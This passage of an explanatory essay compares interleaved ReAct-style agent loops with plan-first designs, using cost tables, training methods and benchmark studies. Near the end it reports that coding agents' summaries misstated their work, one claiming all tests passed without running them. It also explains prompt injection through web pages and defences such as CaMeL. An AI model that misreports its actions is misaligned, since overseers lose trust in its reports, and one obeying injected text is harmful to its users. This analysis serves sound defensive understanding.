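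| Terms | Loop | Planning first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 9,500 | 3,000 | 3.2 |
| Reads at 10% | 3,595 | 3,000 | 1.2 |
| Reads at 5% | 3,235 | 3,000 | 1.1 |
| Reads at 2.5% | 3,055 | 3,000 | 1.0 |

If an agent handles many tasks in quick succession, the fixed prompt may already be cached when a task begins. If all 1,500 of its tokens are cached and reads are billed at 10%, the loop costs 1,870 and planning first costs 1,650. With reads at 2.5%, the loop is cheaper, at about 1,220 against 1,540. This is because everything the solver reads is still billed at full price, and its 500 tokens of instructions fall short of the 1,024 that OpenAI requires before it caches anything.

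Agents don't always get the full caching discount. A five-minute cache can expire while a slow tool runs, and a program that trims old observations to save space changes the text and loses the discount from that point on. Caching also doesn't reduce the price of the text the model writes, which is partly why Anthropic's example of a ten-turn conversation became only 53% cheaper, while a chat about a long stored book became 90% cheaper. The repeated text also still fills the context window.

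OpenAI reports that caching can cut the wait for a reply's first token by up to 80%, but caching doesn't let a loop run its searches in parallel. A loop that makes one call per turn still has to wait for each result before it asks for the next. Caching therefore reduces LLMCompiler's speed advantage less than ReWOO's cost advantage, at least against loops that don't use parallel calls.

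## Why did the interleaved loop become the usual design?

The plan-and-execute systems of 2023 addressed weaknesses in the ReAct loop, but over the next three years developers mostly fixed the loop itself. They built tool calls into model interfaces and made room for longer records. The largest change was that they began to train models on whole attempts at a task.

### Tool calls built into the interface

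A developer using the original ReAct prompt had to teach the command format through worked examples, then extract the commands from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023) introduced a feature that replaced both steps. The developer describes each available function in a fixed format. The model either replies in words or returns a structured call, such as one to send an email with a given address and text, and the developer's program runs it. OpenAI had fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a user's request needs a function and to write the call correctly.

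This moved part of the skill into the model from the worked examples in the prompt, on which ReAct agents had depended heavily.

Simon Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, wrote on the day OpenAI released function calling that it was "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". OpenAI's announcement refers to lessons from ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of connecting the chatbot to outside services, but doesn't mention ReAct, so it isn't evidence that the ReAct paper inspired the feature.

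### Room for longer records

On the same day, OpenAI released a version of gpt-3.5-turbo with a 16,000-token context window, four times the standard size, at 0.3 cents per 1,000 input tokens. Filling it cost about 5 cents, less than half what filling GPT-3's much smaller window had once cost. The larger window also helped with the kind of ReAct attempt that had run out of context in Xu and colleagues' tests a month earlier.

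The MiniMax-M2 models, whose weights are public, accept 192,000 tokens. A large window is only useful if the model can draw on all of it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a test of this in which some versions used a mechanism that needs less computation and concentrates on recent text. On tasks that fit within 32,000 tokens, the differences were small and mixed. On longer agent tasks, the versions with this mechanism did worse. The score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified fell from 54.7% to 50.2%, and MiniMax kept the mechanism that needs more computation.

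Even so, the record can outgrow the context window. In MiniMax's web-search tests, the surrounding program deletes all earlier replies and tool results once they take up 30% of the window, or about 58,000 tokens, so that the search can continue.

### Libraries that shipped the loop

In early May 2023, seven months after the ReAct paper, all of LangChain's agents still used the loop. This design was easy to build because developers needed no separate planner, no way to turn a plan into a list of steps, and no rule for when to revise the plan. Its simplicity probably helped it spread, though I know of no measurement that separates the effect of simplicity from that of performance.

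Later libraries dropped the ReAct prompt and kept the loop. When Claude 4 came out in 2025, the agent library Strands Agents was advertised as no longer requiring developers to define a rigid workflow. Developers supply a model, some tools and a prompt, and the library keeps calling the model until the task is complete. The research organisation Epoch AI also tests models in a simple loop, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

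### Benchmarks that reward only the result

Jansen could score a plan in 2020 without running it because ALFRED came with reference plans. The benchmarks that shaped agent development after 2023 gave no credit for a plan. WebArena (July 2023) places an agent on working copies of websites and, for tasks that change something, checks the site's final state. SWE-bench (October 2023) gives the model a software project and a description of a reported problem, and the model has to produce a patch, or set of code changes. Unit tests, which the model never sees, then check whether the patched code behaves correctly. Even a perfect description of the fix scores zero without a working patch.

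In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human annotators had checked. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 would take a person less than 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI later wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the score had become a standard figure in announcements of leading models. Companies were therefore competing on a score that a model could raise only by producing working code.

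Scoring by results, like scoring against a reference plan, can reject a sound solution. Epoch AI warns that a sound patch can fail because it renames a method that the tests call. But the tests accept any patch that produces the expected behavior, and a program can run them thousands of times without human help. This made them useful for training as well as evaluation.

### How training on whole trajectories works

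OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning taught models to recognise the need for a function and write the call. In reinforcement learning on trajectories, the developer rewards the outcome of an entire attempt. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which it takes from ReAct. A trajectory is

y = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_T)

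where each a is something the model wrote, each o is a tool's result, and a_T is the final answer. The reward R(y) depends on whether that answer is correct. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise the average reward over questions q and over the trajectories that the model itself produces:

J(π_θ) = E_q E_(y ~ π_θ) [R(y)]

In practice the process has several stages:

1. **Show the model what a loop looks like.** *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a 560-billion-parameter model, explains that a raw model knows little about working with tools and explores inefficiently. Its developers therefore added synthetic agent trajectories before reinforcement learning. MiniMax sampled many attempts, kept those that passed its checks, and fine-tuned M2 on records that mix reasoning, actions and results.
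2. **Let the model attempt tasks.** A program carries out each tool call and returns the real result. For bug-fixing tasks, MiniMax uses past changes to public software projects.
3. **Score the attempt.** A bug fix has to pass tests that failed before the original repair, and must not break tests that already passed.
4. **Update the weights.** Training changes the probability of what the model wrote. MiniMax treats everything else, including tool results and any trimming of the history, as part of the environment.
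5. **Repeat with the updated model.** MiniMax gradually moves to harder tasks and longer contexts.

Suppose a model tries to fix one bug four times, and only the attempt in which it reran the tests after editing succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. A simple form of the update makes the text of the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It makes the text of each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If rerunning the tests is correlated with success across many bugs, the model learns to do it, even though nobody wrote an example of this behavior.

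The update also reinforces whatever useless steps the successful attempt contained. MiniMax found a reward for the outcome alone insufficient for trajectories with thousands of actions, so it combines three rewards at each step:

r = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf

Here r_perf rewards success at the task, while r_process rewards well-structured reasoning and penalises faults such as badly formed tool calls. The speed term r_speed is larger when the attempt finishes faster than a reference time, and α and β weight the two extra terms. Running independent calls together saves time, so the speed term favours requesting several at once, as LLMCompiler did. Training on trajectories therefore doesn't necessarily produce an agent that stops after every action.

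This kind of training had precedents in Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2 agent, which trained on its own successes, and in Yao and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of PaLM. By 2025 it was being done at a larger scale and on a wider range of tasks. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, it reported using ten times as much training compute for reinforcement learning as before, and said that this training had taught the models when to use tools as well as how.

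MiniMax reported that its M2 model scored 44.0% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, while M2.5 scored 76.3% and M2.7 scored 77.8%. It found that the largest improvements in the series came on kinds of task that it had added to the training data. The gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the data and the training system changed together, but it shows how much a model's skill in the loop can improve between releases.

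The skill can also be narrow. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes an early version of M2 that did well on benchmarks, but whose performance collapsed when the team changed the program around it. Adding more tools to the training didn't solve the problem, so the team also varied the instructions, the environments and the tools' replies.

A model that reasons well also does not always use tools well. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct plans for 94% of planning problems, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, but was much worse than GPT-4o at calling tools correctly.

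### Reasoning between tool calls

The first reasoning models usually reasoned once, before they acted. Alex Albert of Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company's earlier models did all their reasoning up front and then called tools. Anthropic had worked around this with a "think" tool, which let the model write down its reasoning in the middle of a task. In most cases, it now recommends built-in reasoning instead.

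On 22 May 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4* announced models that could alternate between reasoning and tool use, initially as a test feature. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, illustrates the difference this makes with a user who has sold 150 units at $50 each and wants to compare the revenue with the monthly average.

| Stage | Reasoning once | Interleaved reasoning |
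|---|---|---|
| Start | Reasons about both steps, then calls the calculator | Reasons about the sum, then calls the calculator |
| After the result 7,500 | Queries the database | Reasons that it now needs the average, then queries the database |
| After the result 5,200 | Answers that the total is 44% above average | Works out the comparison, then gives the same answer |

Both versions are closed loop, and the one that reasons only once resembles the "merged thoughts" that Verma and colleagues tested. The extra reasoning changes nothing for a question this simple, but it should help more when a result is surprising. The MiniMax developer gives this as one reason for adopting it. The other is that a single block of reasoning at the start isn't enough to keep a model following its instructions through a very long task.

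MiniMax (2025) measured what happens when the surrounding program deletes the model's earlier reasoning and keeps only its actions and their results.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench (research questions) | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

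The gain varies widely. The later technical report lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, but the 2.2-point gain in that area is the smallest in this table. MiniMax had trained the model with its earlier reasoning in view, so deleting that reasoning put the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The results are good evidence that the program running the model should handle earlier reasoning as training did. They don't compare interleaved reasoning with reasoning once at the start, since the model could reason between calls in both columns.

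This match was hard to achieve in 2025 because the most widely used interface, OpenAI's Chat Completions, had no way to send reasoning back to the model. OpenAI's newer interface could preserve it around function calls. On current Claude models, reasoning between tool calls is automatic in "adaptive" mode, in which the model varies how much it reasons. With the newest models, a request that forces a tool call in this mode returns an error.

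### Recorded influence and later explanations

A fairly small group wrote the early papers. Jason Wei and Xuezhi Wang worked together on both chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. Both studies used Google's PaLM, as did SayCan and ReAct. Shunyu Yao, who led CALM and ReAct, also co-wrote SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that later rewarded the interleaved loop. A Shunyu Yao is also among the many contributors OpenAI lists for o3 and o4-mini. This is probably the same person, but the list doesn't give each contributor's role, so it doesn't establish that ReAct shaped the training.

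Some of the influences on this design are documented. LangChain named ReAct as the source of its design, and researchers who train agents still cite it as the format of their trajectories. MiniMax's developer credits discussions with professors Junxian He and Wenhu Chen for the conclusion that agents need interleaved thinking, and the company linked to Anthropic's guidance on the subject.

The explanations that developers gave later are weaker evidence. Albert and MiniMax were describing products they had just released, and neither offered a controlled comparison of reasoning once and reasoning throughout. Their main argument, that a tool's result can't be known in advance, is sound, but it was already clear from the ALFWorld agents of 2020 and 2021, so it can't by itself explain why the whole field moved after 2023. Better interfaces, cheaper context and training on trajectories explain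 the timing better, because each made a known design more practical.

### Software repair with a fixed pipeline

Software repair is a useful test of these explanations because a fixed procedure did very well there at first. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that finds the code that probably needs changing, generates repairs, and checks them. The language model does the work within each of these three stages but can't choose tools or plan its own steps. When the paper appeared that July, Agentless had the best result among open-source systems on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, at low cost. In August, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI tested it with Agentless, the best open-source program for running the model.

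The benchmark suits a pipeline because the model has the whole project from the start, so nothing is hidden as the mug was in the ALFWorld example. Agentless also uses feedback. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), it writes several tests meant to reproduce the bug, runs them on the original code, and uses the results to select one. It uses results at points its designers chose in advance, much like the robot programs with built-in checks.

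The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (31 January 2025). On the same 477 tasks, o3-mini solved 39% with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's own tools for repeatedly editing and debugging files. That gap of about 105 tasks is far larger than chance would produce. The loop may not account for all of it, because the two runs used slightly different versions of the model and scored failed attempts differently, and OpenAI had designed the tools itself. With Agentless, the older model o1 solved 48%, more than o3-mini. Changing the surrounding program was enough to reverse that order, which supports Epoch AI's view that this program affects the score as much as the model does.

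Pipelines kept improving. On the 2025 leaderboards, Agentless reached 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and PatchPilot, which extends it with a step for reflecting on failed reproductions, reached 64.6%. These entries may use different language models, so the scores don't show how much the designs contributed. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% with only a command line and a file editor. Anthropic had dropped the "planning tool" it gave the previous model, and it ran this test without extended thinking. A strong score therefore didn't require a dedicated planning step or long written reasoning between calls.

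By September 2026 the leading models could solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97%, using Mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source loop. Such scores probably overstate the models' ability on new problems, since OpenAI had warned in February that the benchmark's problems or solutions were increasingly leaking into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. MiniMax's comparison on SWE-bench Pro ran every model in an agent loop, so it includes no current score for a fixed pipeline.

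The agents that outperformed Agentless still used one part of its method. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic ran several attempts at each task in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's existing tests, as Agentless does, and had another model choose among the rest. This raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and that of the smaller Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. Each attempt was an interleaved loop, but the order of sampling, filtering and choosing was fixed in advance.

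## When does writing a plan first still help?

By 2025, researchers had mostly stopped comparing fixed plans with agents that read the results of their actions. Newer experiments usually give a plan to an agent that already runs in a loop and measure whether it completes more tasks. The plan is often a list of sub-goals or a set workflow, so the agent still chooses each action as it goes.

### A planning format before and after training

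In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work towards explicit sub-goals. On every turn the model writes whether to keep or switch its current sub-goal, then the sub-goal itself, then one command. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the sub-goals might be to find the cup, clean it and put it away. The agent picks each sub-goal during the task instead of writing a full plan at the start.

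To measure what this format contributes by itself, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld with three existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. They compared ReAct prompts with the sub-goal format, which they call Plan-Execute. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Training algorithm | ReAct | Plan-Execute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% | −5.4 |
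| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% | +13.1 |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% | −1.3 |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% | +4.4 |

Without training, the more structured format hurt performance, possibly because such a small model follows instructions poorly. After training, the format helped with two of the three algorithms, but only the PPO gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. It seems a model has to learn to use the format.

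HiPER adds its own training method to the format. A single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which decisions deserved it, so HiPER estimates the value of sub-goals and commands separately. For the decision to switch sub-goals in situation s, it computes

gain from switching = V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)

V_high(s) is the expected reward if the agent picks a new sub-goal now, and V_low(s, o) is the expected reward if it continues with the current one, o. Suppose the agent has just picked up the cup, and continuing to "find the cup" is worth 0.3 while a new sub-goal is worth 0.7. The gain from switching is 0.4. If the model had a 25% chance of switching and did switch, training reinforces that choice with a weight of (1 − 0.25) × 0.4 = 0.3. If it didn't switch, the weight is (0 − 0.25) × 0.4 = −0.1, which makes staying less likely next time.

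With HiPER, the small model solved 95.3% of tasks, 4.2 points more than with GiGPO and the same prompt. A fine-tuned GPT-2 did about as well in 2021, but it was trained on thousands of expert demonstrations, whereas HiPER used only whether the model's attempts succeeded.

### Plans for web and coding agents

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits a web agent into a planner and an executor, which acts in the browser. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-checked WebArena tasks, an executor without special training completed 44.2% of tasks when paired with a planner that revises its plan during the task. Fine-tuning the executor on the benchmark's training data raised this to 48.5%, and adding 923 synthetic trajectories raised it to 53.9%. Having the models also write a chain of thought raised it to 57.6%, or six more tasks.

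All four versions include a planner, so the scores don't measure how much planning itself helps, but they do show that a planner needs a capable executor. The planner also needed varied training data. When Erdogan and colleagues trained it only on the 1,113 plans in the benchmark's training set, it overfitted and planned badly for new tasks.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares several ways of writing plans on 158 WebArena tasks that its baseline agent had consistently failed. Together, the planning set-ups solved 45 of them (28%) at least once. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each set-up had five attempts at every task. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 45% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. Agents that revised their plans often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked sub-tasks as finished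 too early.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a better-controlled test, in which the same agent attempted the same 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with and without a prescribed workflow of researching, planning, implementing and verifying. The agent used GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Solved without the workflow | Solved with it | Change in cost |
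|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 35 | +56% |
| Medium | 36 | 40 | +6% |
| High | 40 | 43 | −7% |

At medium effort, the workflow won eight tasks and lost four. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time, so the gains are uncertain. At low effort, the workflow added a large extra cost without improving results.

Agents with similar success rates can also differ in how they reach their answers. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tests agents on diagnosing faults in cloud systems. In its plan-and-execute agent, a planner picks what to investigate, a ReAct agent investigates it, and the planner then decides the next step. On one of the benchmark's two systems, this agent made the right diagnosis in 62% of cases, about the same as the coding agent OpenCode (63%) and a little below Codex (67%). But it collected the complete supporting evidence in only 50% of cases, compared with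 71% for OpenCode and 81% for Codex. An engineer who has to justify a repair would probably prefer the agents that collect more evidence.

### Giving an agent a plan, and making it follow the plan

The most direct recent comparison comes from Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They ran three models on household, web and coding tasks with several designs:

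- **Loop:** a ReAct agent without a plan.
- **Loop with plan:** the model writes a plan, and the same ReAct agent receives it as part of its prompt.
- **Fixed plan:** a program goes through the complete plan step by step and never revises it.
- **Revised plan:** the same, but the model can change the remaining steps after seeing a result.
- **Planner and workers:** a planner divides the task into sub-goals, hands them to workers and combines what they return.

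| Benchmark and model | Loop | Loop with plan | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
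| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% |
| **WebArena** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.8% |

Putting a plan in the prompt changed success by less than five points in every row. Having a program enforce a fixed plan changed success much more, raising it above the plain loop's in six rows and lowering it in three. The fixed plans for ALFWorld average about six steps, so a step is probably a sub-goal, such as finding the mug, and the agent can still look around while pursuing it.

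The plain loop looks like a weak baseline, though. Oota and colleagues gave it only the task description and goal, and Gemma-4-26B solved 11% of ALFWorld tasks with it. The much smaller and older Gemma 2 solved 62% in 2024 with ReAct's original worked examples. ALFWorld scores depend heavily on worked examples, so enforced plans may help partly by supplying a procedure that the examples would also have supplied.

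A sixth design, search, writes about three plans, runs each of them and has a judge pick the best attempt. It produced the paper's headline result, a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek. But three independent tries at a 48% success rate would include at least one success 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³), so a good judge could get most of that gain by choosing among three runs of a plain loop. Oota and colleagues ran a similar check, in which three tries with the planner-and-workers design solved 96% of the tasks, slightly more than search did.

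A judge model's ratings of plans were a poor guide to success. The judge rated DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans 2.84 out of 3 in the loop with a plan, which solved 48% of tasks, but 2.53 in the search design, which solved 91%. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18.

### Do agents do what they planned?

Oota and colleagues also checked how often the loop carried out its plan. They counted a run as faithful only if its actions matched every step in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. Between 12% and 27% of runs were faithful on SWE-bench and ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web (another web benchmark) and 42% to 68% on WebArena. On ALFWorld, the share of faithful runs fell from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for plans of six or seven.

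This is a strict standard. DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans averaged 6.2 steps and it kept to 27% of the plans, as would happen if it carried out each step about 81% of the time (0.81^6.2 ≈ 0.27). The measure is also rough. When two people judged 100 of these runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as their agreement with the program.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied a plan that comes from the developer. SWE-agent, a program for software repair, has a standard plan in its system prompt: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They changed this plan in several ways, including removing it, dropping or reordering steps, and repeating it every five steps. They recorded 21,120 runs with four models and scored how closely each run kept to the plan:

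compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan. One agent navigated to a file, patched it and submitted, skipping two of the four planned phases. It scored 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance, the geometric mean of the three, was 0.63.

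Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models on SWE-bench Verified. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed the same workflow without being told to, and large for DeepSeek-R1. But without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the model had followed the plan by writing a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and the model kept adjusting its patch to pass it.

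They also conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none. That claim is less secure, partly because DeepSeek-R1 began to write malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the reproduction step was missing, and those errors are weak evidence about planning. Repeating the full plan every five steps raised success for all four models, and this held when they looked only at bugs with consistent results across repeated runs.

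An agent may be following its plan even if removing the plan changes its behavior only slightly. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested customer-service tasks in which an agent could usefully read two records in either order. They gave it a plan that put record A first, a plan that put record B first, or no plan. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna chose A first 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan lowered that rate by 6 points, while replacing it with the B-first plan lowered it by 91. The model was following the plan closely, but the A-first plan mostly matched what it would have done anyway.

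That default can depend merely on the order in which information is presented. In a related test, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the account's records. Without a plan, the same model went from choosing A first 96.7% of the time on the retail tasks to never doing so. With a plan, it followed the stated priority in both orders.

But following a plan didn't make the agents more successful. Over 1,080 complete attempts, agents given a plan did between 19.4 points worse and 8.3 points better than agents without one, depending on the model and the kind of task. For the retail and airline tasks, none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Gemini used about 50% more tokens on the airline tasks when it had a plan.

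Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a plan keeps affecting a model's internal computation. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for a plan before its second ALFWorld command, then replayed the same run with the request and the plan deleted. Before each command, they compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces its next word, in the two versions. On a scale where 0 means the states point the same way, the difference was 0.453 before the first command after the plan and 0.110 before the next. This drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, because its later thoughts repeat parts of the plan and those thoughts stayed in the replay. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

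A separate test is more relevant to developers who have to shorten an agent's history. Each version had 150 runs.

| What stayed in the context | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders | 24.7% |

The last three figures are too close to tell apart. Keeping the plan didn't make up for losing the record of what the agent had seen and done. Liu and colleagues' reminders helped, but their agents also had the ordinary record of the task. So a plan probably helps when the agent also has that record, but is a poor substitute for it.

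### Plans that a person approves

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a plan mode in which it can read files and search a project but can't edit anything until the user accepts its plan. This lets the user correct a misunderstanding in the plan before the agent edits any files.

A plan is far quicker to review than a log of the agent's actions, but agents don't always carry out the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, mostly Claude Code. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, the median plan had six steps and the median session had 59 actions. These sessions include plans that nobody was asked to approve. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had stated. The true share may be lower, because a language model extracted the steps and about a fifth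 of those in a hand-checked sample weren't in the agent's text.

Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, plausible range 0.74 to 1.35), so departing from the plan wasn't a sign of bad work. An agent that learns something partway through a task often should change course.

The agent's final summary is a bigger problem for oversight. It mentioned about one action in eleven, and the further the agent had strayed from its plan, the more the summary resembled the plan instead of what the agent had done. In some summaries, the agent reported results without having taken the necessary action. In one, it reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. A user who approves a plan and then reads only the summary could easily conclude that the agent followed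 the plan, so approving the plan doesn't replace checking the changes.

### Planners that divide the work

In the planner-and-workers design, the planner only has to divide the job into parts, and agents that read their own results work out how to do each one. Oota and colleagues' version did better than the plain loop in all nine rows of the table above. On Mind2Web, it scored lowest of the four planning patterns for every model, though no pattern scored above 15%.

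Its plans for ALFWorld contained 10 to 13 small steps, and agents often didn't finish them. With Qwen, the agents completed the whole plan in 30% of tasks but solved 71%. Evidently many steps were unnecessary, or the agents reached the goal before the end of the list, so the benefit can't depend on the planner getting every step right. Dividing the work probably helps by giving each worker a short, clear job, as ADaPT did when it split a task after a failure. Oota and colleagues also found that enforced plans helped most on longer tasks, where the plain loop's success fell most sharply.

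### Plans fixed before the agent reads outside text

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that existing web agents largely follow the ReAct pattern. The page and the user's goal therefore enter the same prompt, and text written by a stranger can influence what the agent does next. Hiding instructions in such text is called prompt injection.

Planning first can limit this influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a message from a colleague and add the meeting to a calendar. A planner that sees only the request can write three steps:

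1. Read the message.
2. Extract the date and time.
3. Create a calendar entry.

A program then runs those steps and no others. The message can change the date in the entry, but it can't add a step that sends an email or deletes a file. ReWOO's plans already had this property, although ReWOO was designed to save tokens.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, applies the idea deliberately. One model writes a short program from the user's request without seeing any outside text. A separate model, which has no access to tools, reads that text and returns only the values the program needs. The surrounding software tracks where each value came from and can refuse to pass it to a tool that shouldn't receive it. This check matters because outside text can supply a harmful value, such as the wrong recipient, even when the steps are fixed.

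This protection limits the tasks the agent can do. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a message requests, the right steps depend on the message, so no planner can write them beforehand. The loop lets the agent choose each step based on what it has just observed, which helps it in an unfamiliar kitchen but also exposes it to outside instructions.

### Conditions that favour a plan

Whether writing a plan first helps depends mostly on how much the agent knows at the start. In ALFWorld, where objects are hidden, letting the model revise its plan raised success by 4 to 11 points over a fixed plan for all three models that Oota and colleagues tested. In SWE-bench, where the agent has the whole project from the start, revision lowered success by 6 to 8 points for two models and raised it by 2 for the third. Reading results shouldn't hurt in principle, since *Testing the Planning Claims of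 LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) proves that an agent that plans by acting can match or exceed the success rate of the same model planning in advance. When a fixed plan does better anyway, the model is probably handling its results badly, so the fixed plan's advantage may shrink as models improve.

A plan can be worth writing when a wrong action would do serious harm, even if the plan doesn't raise the success rate. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compares agents that only follow a plan with agents that also check steps before running them. With GPT-5.4 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, the agent without checks had the highest final success, at 69%, but it scored 0.48 on a measure of how reliable its early steps were, while the agent with checks scored 0.94. Reliable early steps matter more when an agent is about to make a payment than when it can undo a mistake. Actions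 that are hard to reverse are rare in ordinary coding. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, about 0.3% of actions matched a list of such commands, which included deleting a whole folder. A developer could require a plan or a check for those actions alone and leave the rest to the loop.

Planning first can also save time when steps are independent. An agent working in a loop can now get most of that saving on short tool calls by requesting them in parallel, so planning first helps more when the independent parts are long jobs that separate workers can do at once.

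If a person or a program has to check the plan before anything happens, the agent must write one first, even if that lowers its success rate. The check is useful only to the extent that the agent follows the approved plan. A plan that is only in the prompt of a looping agent constrains its actions weakly, so a system that relies on approval needs a program that either restricts the agent to the approved steps or requests new approval before the agent changes them.
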